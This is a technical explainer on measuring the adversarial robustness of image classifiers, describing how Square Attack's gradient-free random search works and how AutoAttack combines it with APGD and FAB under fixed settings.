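# Square Attack in AutoAttack and RobustBench: gradient-free testing of adversarial robustness

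## How robustness to adversarial examples is measured, and how gradients can mislead

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat", "ship" and "truck". Its answer is the class with the highest score. Nearly all image classifiers today are neural networks, and an attacker can often turn a right answer into a wrong one by changing a picture's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. The changed picture is called an adversarial example. For more than a decade, researchers have proposed defenses, which are training methods or extra components meant to make networks resist such changes, and other researchers have broken most of them.

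A common test for a new defense is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks from Croce and Hein's *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). It also supplies the scores for the public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues describe in *RobustBench* (2021). Three of the attacks use gradients, the derivatives that give, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change hurts the network most. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random instead, because gradients can mislead. When they do, a test that relies on them gives a vulnerable network a high score.

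### What robust accuracy means

If a classifier correctly assigns an image x to class y, Croce and Hein define an adversarial example for x as another image x′ that meets three conditions. The classifier's top class for x′ is not y, x′ lies within a distance ε of x, and x′ is a valid image, with every colour value between 0 and 1. The distance limit is the core of the threat model, which is the set of changes an attacker may make. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, also includes the attacker's goals and knowledge in the threat model. RobustBench fixes both, counting any wrong answer as a success and assuming that the attacker knows the whole network.

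Robustness is usually measured on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes with 10,000 test images, under the L-infinity distance with ε = 8/255. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single colour value, so on a scale from 0 to 255 the attacker may change all 3,072 values by up to 8 each. The limit should be small enough that the right label stays the same. Carlini and colleagues point out that at ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey, and then no classifier can do better than guess. They concede that limits of this type match real attackers poorly, but argue that a network which fails here will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

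Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under *every* allowed change. Nobody can test all these changes, and computing the exact value is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so researchers try to find upper and lower bounds on it.

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose a network misclassifies 1,300 of 10,000 unmodified test images, and an attack then finds adversarial examples for 4,000 more. Anyone can verify these 5,300 failures by checking the network's outputs. For the other 4,700 images, either no adversarial example exists or the attack missed it. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 47%, and a better attack can only lower that bound.

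A certificate is a mathematical proof that no allowed change to a particular image alters the network's answer. The share of images with certificates is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because images without one may still be safe. This bound is sometimes close to the upper bound found by attacks. Croce and Hein mention a network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a verified lower bound of 93.32%, and their attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the bounds are about 0.6 points apart. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists a network from a certified training method called SABR with 35.7% accuracy under attack and 35.3% certified accuracy, but it classifies only 52.0% of unaltered images correctly. For networks trained without certification in mind, certified bounds tend to be far too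 low to be useful, so Croce and colleagues left them out of RobustBench and report only upper bounds.

An attack that fails for a trivial reason, such as a bad step size, raises the published score just as real robustness would. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's obscurity to an attack as its true worst-case loss minus the loss that the attack causes. A model with high obscurity has many adversarial examples that the attack doesn't find.

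### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss L, a number that grows as the network's answer for the true class y gets worse (usually the cross-entropy, the same loss that ordinary training minimises). Starting from the original image or a random point near it, PGD repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the colour values. Each step uses only the gradient's sign, so it moves each value up or down by the full step size α, whichever way increases the loss. The projection Π then clips any value that is more than ε from the original. Although the method is called projected gradient descent, it is strictly ascent, because it increases the loss. With a single step of size ε, it reduces to an older attack, the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM).

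A network's measured robustness depends on how thoroughly the attack searches for adversarial examples. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which made PGD the standard attack, reports that one CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Croce and Hein later tested a released CIFAR-10 model from this work and measured a robust accuracy of 44.04%, down from the reported 47.04%.

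The same paper turned the attack into a defense, adversarial training. During training, PGD first perturbs each batch of images to make the loss as high as it can (the inner maximisation), and the training step then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on those perturbed images (the outer minimisation). This reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images to about 87%, compared with 95% for a network trained normally. But the robustness has largely held up. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as empirically robust, but says that it scales poorly with model size and does not carry over from one threat model to another.

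The loss surface has many separate peaks, so PGD could stop at one well below the highest. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the peaks it reached, though far apart, had very similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This is decent evidence that PGD can be trusted on the networks they tested, some with ordinary and some with adversarial training. It does not rule out isolated higher peaks, as they acknowledge, and it offers no assurance for a defense that damages the gradients.

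### Three ways to obfuscate a gradient

Many defenses did damage them. Gradient masking is the general term for a network whose gradients are of no use for finding adversarial examples, although the examples exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the design of the defense makes this happen, a distinction that later authors often drop. They sorted the causes into three:

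- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because some component is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces each colour value with a row of zeros and ones, so the input moves in jumps and has no useful slope.
- Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. Stochastic activation pruning switches off a random selection of neurons on every run, and a gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next.
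- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation, in which the derivative shrinks towards zero or blows up. PixelDefend runs each image through a slow generative "purifier" before classifying it, and differentiating through all those steps gives next to nothing usable.

All three defenses still had adversarial examples. Against thermometer encoding, the team used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real component forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. With a perturbation limit of 0.031, about 8/255, accuracy fell to 0% from the 50% that the defense's developers had measured. Against activation pruning, averaging the gradient over ten random runs was enough to reduce accuracy to 0%. BPDA also reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%.

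Uesato and colleagues attacked PixelDefend with a different method, SPSA, which never differentiates the network. It makes small random changes to the image and estimates a gradient from the differences in the network's outputs. In their tests, PixelDefend had appeared 75% robust, and SPSA reduced that to below 10%. SPSA did this without requiring a substitute for the purifier, which is much of the appeal of gradient-free attacks as a routine check.

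A network can also learn to mask its gradients without anyone designing it to. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that adversarial training with a one-step attack has two solutions. The network can become robust, or its loss surface can curve so sharply around each training image that the single gradient step points in a useless direction. Both give a low loss, so the training loss does not distinguish them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) gives an example in which a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples correctly classified 71% of clean images and 77% of FGSM-attacked images, but 0% of images attacked with PGD.

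### When the attacker who knows less does better

Carlini and colleagues suggest checking for misleading gradients by running a black-box attack, which uses only the network's outputs, alongside white-box attacks, which use its internals. If the black-box attack succeeds more often, the gradients are suspect. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the results image by image as well as on average, since there should be very few images on which only the black-box attack succeeds.

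A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can also query the network. The attacker can ignore the weights and copy any black-box attack, so the best white-box attack is at least as good as the best black-box one. When a particular gradient attack nevertheless does worse than a black-box attack, the adversarial examples it missed do exist, and the extra information has somehow made its search worse.

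Thermometer encoding had shown this sign before anyone broke it. In the original tests, the version with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy against a white-box attack, but only 67% against adversarial examples made on a different network. This second kind of attack is called a transfer attack, and it counts as black-box because it never uses the target's gradients. BPDA later reduced the defence's accuracy to 30%. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For an ordinary network, the white-box attack caused 69.6% errors and the best transferred one 43.8%. For the version trained on one-step attacks, a transferred attack caused more errors than the white-box attack, 36.3% compared with 26.6%.

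A black-box attack can beat a white-box attack even when the network's gradients are fine, because a white-box attacker's extra knowledge doesn't guarantee that a particular algorithm will use it well. For example, a few PGD steps with a badly chosen step size can lose to a long random search. Carlini and colleagues note that white-box attacks at this ε generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks may need over 100,000 queries, so an unequal budget alone could make the black-box attack look stronger. They describe such a result as a reason to look more closely at the gradient attack.

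The absence of this sign, a black-box attack beating a white-box one, is even weaker evidence. Gomes tested a published defense called Adversarial Interpolation that kept 73.5% accuracy under PGD, a white-box attack, and 73.0% under SPSA, a black-box attack. That half-point gap would not raise suspicion, yet AutoAttack cut the same model's accuracy to 39.0%, so SPSA had also failed to get around whatever was holding PGD back. Researchers still rely on this absence as evidence. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, argues against gradient obfuscation on the ground that transferred attacks had no effect while white-box attacks worked, and it leaves black-box attacks that query the model to future work. That is reasonable supporting evidence, but given Gomes's results, it should not settle the question.

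### Why a standard test looked attractive by 2019

Published defenses against adversarial examples had a poor record by 2019. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed detectors of adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defenses that had been accepted at ICLR 2018 and claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. Carlini and colleagues began their 2019 guide by remarking that most papers proposing defenses are quickly shown to be incorrect.

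They recommended that researchers who propose a defense try in earnest to break it with adaptive attacks, which are designed for that one defense. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defenses tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then took thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences, most of which had come with such tests, and broke every one.

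Independent researchers could not keep up with the new defenses either. Carlini and colleagues counted roughly one paper re-evaluating old defenses for every ten proposing new ones. The work was also slow. For the ICLR study, re-implementing the defenses had taken five times as long as attacking them. In 2019, a reader comparing the reported robustness of two defenses was often comparing results from two different custom attacks of unknown quality.

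Croce and Hein concluded that the field lacked a test that works without tuning for each new defense. But Carlini and colleagues had already warned that running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, and the team that broke the thirteen defenses held that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen. Croce and Hein did not claim otherwise, but proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defense, with settings fixed in advance so that the defense's developers could not tune them badly.

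## How Square Attack searches and which settings AutoAttack fixes

Square Attack makes a random change to a picture, queries the network, and keeps the change only if the correct class's score falls relative to the other classes. It is a score-based black-box attack, which means it uses only the network's class scores. In *Square Attack* (2019), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues built it on random search, an optimisation method that Rastrigin introduced in 1963. Croce and Hein, who both worked on it, later made it part of AutoAttack.

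### The search, step by step

The attack tries to lower the margin loss, which is the score of the right class minus the highest score among the other classes:

L(x̂) = f_y(x̂) − max_{k≠y} f_k(x̂)

Here x̂ is the altered image, y is the correct class and f_k is the score for class k. If a network scores a picture of a cat 6.0 for "cat", 4.5 for "dog" and lower for every other class, the margin is 6.0 − 4.5 = 1.5. Once the margin falls below zero, the network misclassifies x̂, and x̂ is an adversarial example.

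For the L-infinity limit, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes, each one pixel wide. For every stripe, choose at random whether to add or subtract ε, separately for red, green and blue. Query the network and record the margin.
2. Look up the current side length in a fixed schedule, and place a square of that size at a random position.
3. For each of the three colour channels, choose +2ε or −2ε at random, and add it to all of that channel's values inside the square.
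4. Clip the result, so that no value is more than ε from the original or outside the range from 0 to 1.
5. Query the network. If the margin is lower than the lowest so far, keep the new image. Otherwise, go back to the previous one.
6. Stop if the network's answer is now wrong or the query budget has run out. Otherwise, return to step 2.

The 2ε in step 3 lets a value switch from one side of the original to the other while staying within the limit. A value at ε above the original that receives −2ε ends up at ε below it. If it receives +2ε instead, clipping returns it to ε above. Each step therefore sets the perturbation in one square to one of eight colours (two signs for each of three channels), and every value stays as far from the original as the limit allows, except where the picture is almost black or white. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this design because successful L-infinity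 perturbations usually have nearly all their values at the limit.

Square Attack uses squares because most image classifiers are convolutional networks, whose first layer passes small square filters over the picture. A square patch completely fills more filter positions than any other shape of the same area. In the paper's tests against an ordinary ImageNet network with ε = 0.05, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares of a single colour, and 401 when it changed scattered pixels with independent signs instead. Both versions eventually fooled the network on every image, so the squares improved only the attack's speed. On another undefended network, VGG-16, the median number of queries was one, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images.

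Andriushchenko and colleagues also proved that a variant of the search converges when the loss is smooth, the perturbation has no limit, and every value in a square gets its own random sign. The proof guarantees only that the search reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, which need not be an adversarial example.

### The settings in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein give Square Attack one run of 5,000 queries per image. They set p, the fraction of the image that the first squares cover, to 0.8. They use these values for every deterministic classifier, on every dataset, and for both L-infinity and L2 limits.

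The schedule halves p at queries 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed these points for a budget of 10,000 queries and rescaled them for other budgets. AutoAttack uses the original points even though its budget is 5,000 queries.

For an image that is w pixels wide, the side of the square is √(p × w²), rounded to a whole number. For CIFAR-10, that is √(p × 1,024):

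| p | Side in pixels | Queries in AutoAttack | Queries if rescaled to a budget of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 29 | 1–10 | 1–5 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 11–50 | 6–25 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 51–200 | 26–100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 201–1,000 | 101–500 |
| 0.05 | 7 | 1,001–2,000 | 501–1,000 |
| 0.025 | 5 | 2,001–4,000 | 1,001–2,000 |
| 0.0125 | 4 | 4,001–5,000 | 2,001–3,000 |
| 0.00625 | 3 | never | 3,001–4,000 |
| 0.003125 | 2 | never | 4,001–5,000 |

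AutoAttack's run ends before the halvings at 6,000 and 8,000, so by this schedule it never tries a square smaller than 4 by 4 pixels. At that size, the last 1,000 queries can cover at most 15% of the 6,728 possible changes (841 positions in the image times eight colours). Finer detail can still arise where squares overlap or where the starting stripes survive, but the attack can't adjust it directly.

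AutoAttack's code may search slightly more finely than the published schedule. Torchattacks, a software library that credits AutoAttack's code for its version of Square Attack, has an extra halving at query 500, so a run of 5,000 queries without rescaling ends with 3-pixel squares. By default, Torchattacks also rescales the schedule, and the same budget then ends with single pixels. Two researchers who report "Square Attack, 5,000 queries, p = 0.8" may therefore have run noticeably different searches.

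*Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) compared AutoAttack's coarse schedule with the original rescaled schedule on 16 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. At 5,000 queries, AutoAttack's schedule gave the weaker attack on all 16, leaving measured robust accuracy higher by 0.1 to 2.8 percentage points, and by about 1.7 on average. At 500 queries it gave the stronger attack on all 16, which fits the idea that large squares work better early in the search and small ones later. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rescaling, though, because the original schedule also started from p = 0.3 instead of AutoAttack's 0.8.

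On five CIFAR-10 networks under an L2 limit, Yatsura and colleagues found that AutoAttack's coarse schedule was stronger by about one point at 5,000 queries. On two ImageNet networks, the two schedules were too close to tell which was stronger, even though AutoAttack's smallest square is 25 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image. Fixed settings that have to suit several datasets and limits will be slightly worse than the best choice for some of them.

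A larger concern is that 5,000 queries are too few for the search to finish. In the same experiments with AutoAttack's schedule, going from 2,500 to 5,000 queries lowered measured accuracy by another 1.9 to 4.5 points on all 16 networks, so the attack was still finding adversarial examples at a good rate when it reached the query limit.

This hardly affects AutoAttack's final figure for most networks, because the gradient attacks do better than Square Attack. On one of the 16 networks, Square Attack with AutoAttack's schedule left 53.6% accuracy on a sample of 1,000 images, while the full ensemble left 43.2% on the whole test set. It matters when the gradient attacks fail, as Croce and Hein saw with the k-winners-take-all defense, where a longer run of Square Attack with restarts found many more adversarial examples than the standard run.

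Square Attack gives similar results from run to run. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran it ten times with different random seeds on an adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues. The measured accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points under the L-infinity limit and 1.4 points under an L2 limit. Restarts could still lower the measured accuracy, because different runs can succeed on different images.

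### Early results on networks with masked gradients

Square Attack was included in AutoAttack partly because of tests on networks whose gradients were already known to be misleading. One was the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist L-infinity perturbations. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it under an L2 limit, where PGD was known to work badly because of gradient masking. L2 distance is the straight-line distance between two images, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others. The L2 version of Square Attack therefore picks two square windows, erases the perturbation in one, and uses the room this frees to add a stronger pattern in the other.

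The other tests used Clean Logit Pairing, a training method that penalises differences between the scores for pairs of unaltered images, and Logit Squeezing, which penalises large scores. A team that included Andriushchenko and Hein had broken both defenses in 2018, but needed up to 10,000 restarts of PGD to do it. The table gives the robust accuracy that remained after each attack, with the number of restarts in brackets:

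| Network and limit | PGD, one run | PGD with restarts | Square Attack, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry MNIST network, L2, ε = 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% (100) | 2.4% |
| Clean Logit Pairing, MNIST, L-infinity, ε = 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% (10,000) | 6.1% |
| Logit Squeezing, MNIST, L-infinity, ε = 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% (10,000) | 2.6% |
| Clean Logit Pairing, CIFAR-10, L-infinity, ε = 16/255 | 2.8% | 0.0% (100) | 0.2% |
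| Logit Squeezing, CIFAR-10, L-infinity, ε = 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% (100) | 7.2% |

The L2 result is the most striking because a researcher who restarted PGD 100 times would have concluded that the network might resist attack on about a third of the images, when almost none were safe. On the logit-pairing networks, one run of Square Attack roughly matched PGD with all its restarts in three cases out of four. On the CIFAR-10 network with Logit Squeezing, it was clearly weaker than PGD with all its restarts but still far better than a single run of PGD.

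Three other black-box attacks, which also work without the network's gradients, were much weaker than Square Attack in the L2 test. They left accuracies of 32.4% for Bandits, which estimates gradients from queries, 75.8% for SimBA, a different kind of random search, and 94.9% for SignHunter. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute SignHunter's failure to its search space, since it tries only the corners of a small box inside the L2 limit. SimBA may have done poorly because it cannot undo the small changes it adds.

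Square Attack also revealed weaknesses that PGD did not in post-averaging, a defense that averages the network's outputs at random points around the image. Robust accuracy under PGD was 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and 76.1% on ImageNet, compared with 15.8% and 0.4% under Square Attack.

Square Attack did well even on MNIST networks that researchers had spent years attacking with gradients. It lowered the Mądry network's accuracy to 88.25% under that network's own L-infinity limit, close to the best white-box result of 88.13%. It lowered the accuracy of a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, to 92.58%, below the previous record of 93.33%. Both results took 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries per image.

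None of these experiments used AutoAttack's exact settings of 5,000 queries and p = 0.8. The L2 test allowed 10,000 queries with p = 0.1, and the logit-pairing tests allowed 20,000 with p = 0.3. The results are good evidence that random search can find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, but weaker evidence that it will find them with AutoAttack's settings.

### Why missing gradients don't matter but scores do

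The search only compares two margins, so it works the same way whether or not the network is differentiable. Against thermometer encoding with ε = 8/255, for example, one step of Square Attack can change every value in a patch by up to 16/255. That is often enough to cross one of the jumps in the encoded input, and the effect then appears in the scores. By contrast, attacks that estimate a gradient from very small changes get an estimate of zero where the scores are flat immediately around the image.

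Very large scores don't hinder the search either. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 would multiply every margin by 1,000 too, so Square Attack would accept and reject exactly the same changes. But this rescaling can make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

The attack does need scores that reveal partial progress. Suppose that a network returned 1 for its chosen class and 0 for all the others. The margin would be 1 for every correctly classified image, and no change could lower it without changing the predicted class. The attack would therefore reject every unsuccessful square and try another random one on the same stripes, so it could succeed only if a single square was enough to change the class.

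Scores that vary from query to query cause a different problem, because a lower margin may be due to chance. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) calls the change in loss from a single step the "one-step improvement signal", and a defense can spoil that signal without making the network more robust. The defense in *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which randomly rescales the scores, cut Square Attack's success rate to about 21% on one network and about 40% on two others.

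## How AutoAttack combines its four attacks

AutoAttack runs Square Attack last, after three attacks that use the network's gradients. Two are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. They differ mainly in the loss they maximize. The third is the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which looks for the smallest change to an image that changes the network's prediction. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

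### How APGD sets its step size

Ordinary PGD uses the same step size whether or not the loss is still rising. In tests by Croce and Hein, its loss usually levelled off after a few iterations, so extra iterations did little. The best step size also varied between networks.

APGD starts with a step size η of 2ε. Under the L-infinity limit, that is enough to carry any colour value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Each iteration first finds the point z that an ordinary PGD step of size η would reach. It then adds momentum, by mixing in a quarter of the previous move:

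xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + 0.75 (z − xₜ) + 0.25 (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) )

At fixed checkpoints, APGD decides whether to halve η. For a run of 100 iterations, the published rule puts the checkpoints at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the early stretches are long and the later ones short. APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At the first checkpoint, for example, at least 17 of the 22 steps must have raised it to avoid a halving.
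- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving η, APGD restarts from the point with the highest loss found so far. If it halves η at every checkpoint, η falls from 2ε to ε/64 by iteration 93. The attack therefore starts by searching across the whole allowed region and ends with small refinements around its best point. With more iterations, the checkpoints are further apart and the broad search lasts longer.

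Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. This comparison favors PGD, because its best version was chosen for each network after the results were known. Most of the networks where APGD lost had masked gradients, and on those PGD did best with a fixed step size of 2ε. Croce and Hein liken PGD with such large steps to an informed random search.

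### Why AutoAttack uses two losses

A network's raw scores for the classes are called logits. If z_y is the logit of the right class, the cross-entropy loss is

CE = −z_y + log Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the individual logits. The weight is p_y − 1 for the right class y and p_i for every other class i, where p_i is the probability the network assigns to class i (the softmax of its logits). When the network is almost certain of the right answer, p_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so all the weights are close to 0.

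Croce and Hein's alternative is the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

Here z_π1 and z_π3 are the largest and third-largest logits, and the numerator is the margin that Square Attack tries to lower. Because the loss is a ratio of two logit differences, it doesn't change when all logits are multiplied by the same positive number or when the same number is added to all of them. DLR is between −1 and 0 when the network classifies the input correctly, and positive when it misclassifies it.

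Suppose that a network has three classes, that the first is correct, and that the logits are 5, 3 and 1. Then DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. The table shows what happens if someone multiplies the network's logits by 100, which changes none of its answers:

| Logits | DLR | Probabilities | Weights in the cross-entropy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | −0.5 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | −0.133, 0.117, 0.016 |
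| 500, 300, 100 | −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 (after rounding) | 0, 0, 0 |

In exact arithmetic, the second probability in the lower row would be about 10⁻⁸⁷. Single precision, the number format that networks usually run in, cannot store a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the probability to zero. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient would work as well as a large one. But a gradient of exactly zero has no sign, so PGD leaves the input unchanged.

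Across the 43 networks, switching the loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered average accuracy by 4.3 to 5.5 points, while switching from PGD to APGD lowered it by 0.8 to 2.0 points. The strongest single setting of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with DLR, while APGD left 54.0% and 48.5%. The MIFPE loss deals with the rounding errors differently and, according to *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025), is more efficient and reliable than cross-entropy or DLR across a range of defenses.

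### Nine targets instead of one

AutoAttack runs APGD once with cross-entropy and then nine times with a targeted form of DLR. Each targeted run tries to raise one particular wrong class t above the right one:

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

The new denominator is necessary because the old one could equal the numerator. If the target were the third-ranked class of a correctly classified image, the loss would be −(z_π1 − z_π3)/(z_π1 − z_π3), which is always −1, so its gradient would be zero. Averaging the third and fourth logits avoids this but requires at least four classes.

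The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. They include every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. However, a run succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, not only the targeted one.

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet, accuracy was lower under targeted APGD than under the untargeted DLR version in 35 of 36 comparisons, sometimes by more than 12 percentage points. Targeted APGD had nine runs and the untargeted version had five, but four extra runs are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

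Targeting is slow, however, and a faster method may get most of the benefit. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) measured both versions on a recent CIFAR-10 network. A single untargeted DLR run lowered accuracy to 68.23% in 276 seconds, and the nine targeted runs lowered it to 67.29% in 1,938 seconds. Their own untargeted attack uses cross-entropy to choose its starting direction, spends a few steps moving away from an unlikely class, and then switches to DLR. It lowered accuracy to 67.44% in 275 seconds, so untargeted DLR may be weaker mostly because of a poor start.

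### How FAB looks for the smallest change

APGD succeeds if it finds any adversarial example within the limit ε. FAB searches for the adversarial example closest to the original image, and succeeds if the one it finds is at most ε away. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) built FAB around the decision boundary, the surface where the right class and a wrong class have equal scores.

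If a network were linear, the L-infinity distance to this boundary would be the gap between the two logits divided by the sum of the absolute values in the gradient of that gap. With a gap of 2 and a gradient sum of 50, changing every colour value by 2/50 = 0.04 would reach the boundary, which is slightly more than 8/255 allows. Multiplying the logits by 100 would give 200/5,000, which is still 0.04. FAB is therefore unaffected by the scale of the logits, like DLR, and it needs no step size.

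Real networks aren't linear, so FAB repeats the calculation from each new point:

1. Approximate the boundary near the current image by a flat surface, using the logits and their gradients.
2. Find the nearest point on that surface to the current image, and the nearest point to the original image, keeping all colour values valid.
3. Move to a blend of the two, stepping slightly past the surface. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the second point gets a weight of at most 10%, which pulls the search towards the original image.
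4. If the network's answer is now wrong, record the image if it is the closest so far. Then go 10% of the way back to the original and continue from there.

The attack then takes a few final steps to search the line between the original and the best adversarial example for one closer to the original. The basic method considers the boundaries with all other classes at every iteration, which takes too much memory with a thousand classes. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that considers one wrong class per run and, like targeted APGD, runs it for nine classes.

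The advantage is clear on networks with extreme logits. In the 2019 paper, PGD with cross-entropy left 90.2% accuracy on a CIFAR-10 network trained with an unusual loss. Dividing the logits by a million reduced that to 12.9%, and also using a larger step size reduced it to 2.5%. FAB left 0.3% without either change. The paper's conclusion that FAB resists gradient masking because it uses only the gradient's direction is too broad, since a defense can spoil the direction as well as the size. On the k-winners-take-all defense, whose output jumps as the image changes, the targeted version of FAB later found no adversarial examples.

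### From four attacks to one score

AutoAttack first sets aside the images that the network misclassifies without any attack. It then runs APGD with cross-entropy, targeted APGD, targeted FAB and Square Attack in that order, trying each attack only on the images for which all earlier ones failed. The robust accuracy is the share of all test images that remain at the end.

Suppose that a network correctly classifies ten images, numbered 1 to 10. The table shows which images each attack would fool if it ran on all ten, and which ones it adds when the attacks run in sequence:

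| Attack | Fooled when run alone | Added in AutoAttack's order | Added in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none |
| Targeted APGD | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6 | none |
| Targeted FAB | 3, 4, 5, 6 | none | 3, 4, 5 |
| Square Attack | 1, 2, 6, 7 | 7 | 1, 2, 6, 7 |

Together, the attacks fool images 1 to 7, so robust accuracy is 30% in either order, compared with 50% for the best single attack. The order does change how much each attack appears to contribute. In AutoAttack's order, FAB appears to contribute nothing, although it can fool four of the ten images. Square Attack can also fool four but is credited with only one, which the other three attacks all missed. Because Square Attack runs last, the drop in accuracy at its stage counts only the images that it fooled and the gradient attacks did not. Measuring what each attack can do alone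 requires running it on every image, and AutoAttack's code has a separate function for this.

The sequence saves time on weak networks because later attacks have fewer images to work on. An image that survives all four attacks takes 9,700 forward and backward passes through the network: 200 for the first attack, 1,800 for targeted APGD, 2,700 for FAB and 5,000 for Square Attack.

Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less is More?* (2025), asked whether the later attacks are worth the extra running time. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the first two attacks had a combined success rate of 32.2% after 556 seconds. Adding FAB and Square Attack raised the running time to 2,449 seconds without changing the success rate. On two other adversarially trained networks, the last two attacks together added at most 0.2 percentage points. But on a network with obfuscated gradients, Square Attack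 raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%, while FAB added nothing.

Melis and colleagues conclude that the last two attacks are mostly overhead for networks that don't obfuscate their gradients. That is right, but someone testing a new defense usually doesn't know whether the network obfuscates its gradients, and Square Attack is in the ensemble partly to detect this.

### Why Square Attack is included and the settings are frozen

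Croce and Hein wanted attacks that fail for different reasons. They included Square Attack because it needs no gradients, had outperformed other black-box attacks and has few settings to choose.

They give two arguments for this diversity. First, an attack can fail badly on a particular network, but in their tests at least one of the others always worked. Even targeted APGD, the most reliable of the four, was once almost 12 points behind the best attack, and each of the other three was more than 50 points behind in its worst case. Second, attacks with similar overall success can fool different images, as in the invented example. This second benefit was small in practice. On 20 of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks they tested at 8/255, the union was within half a point of the best single attack, and on the other five it was at most 2.2 points lower.

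Croce and Hein froze the settings because they regarded bad tuning as a common cause of inflated results, even in papers that tried to follow the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues. They call the attacks "parameter-free", meaning that the user has no settings to choose, although the attacks still contain many fixed numbers, such as the 75% threshold in APGD and the 5,000 queries in Square Attack. Freezing the settings also makes scores comparable. The drawback is that nobody adjusts the attacks when a particular defense requires different settings.

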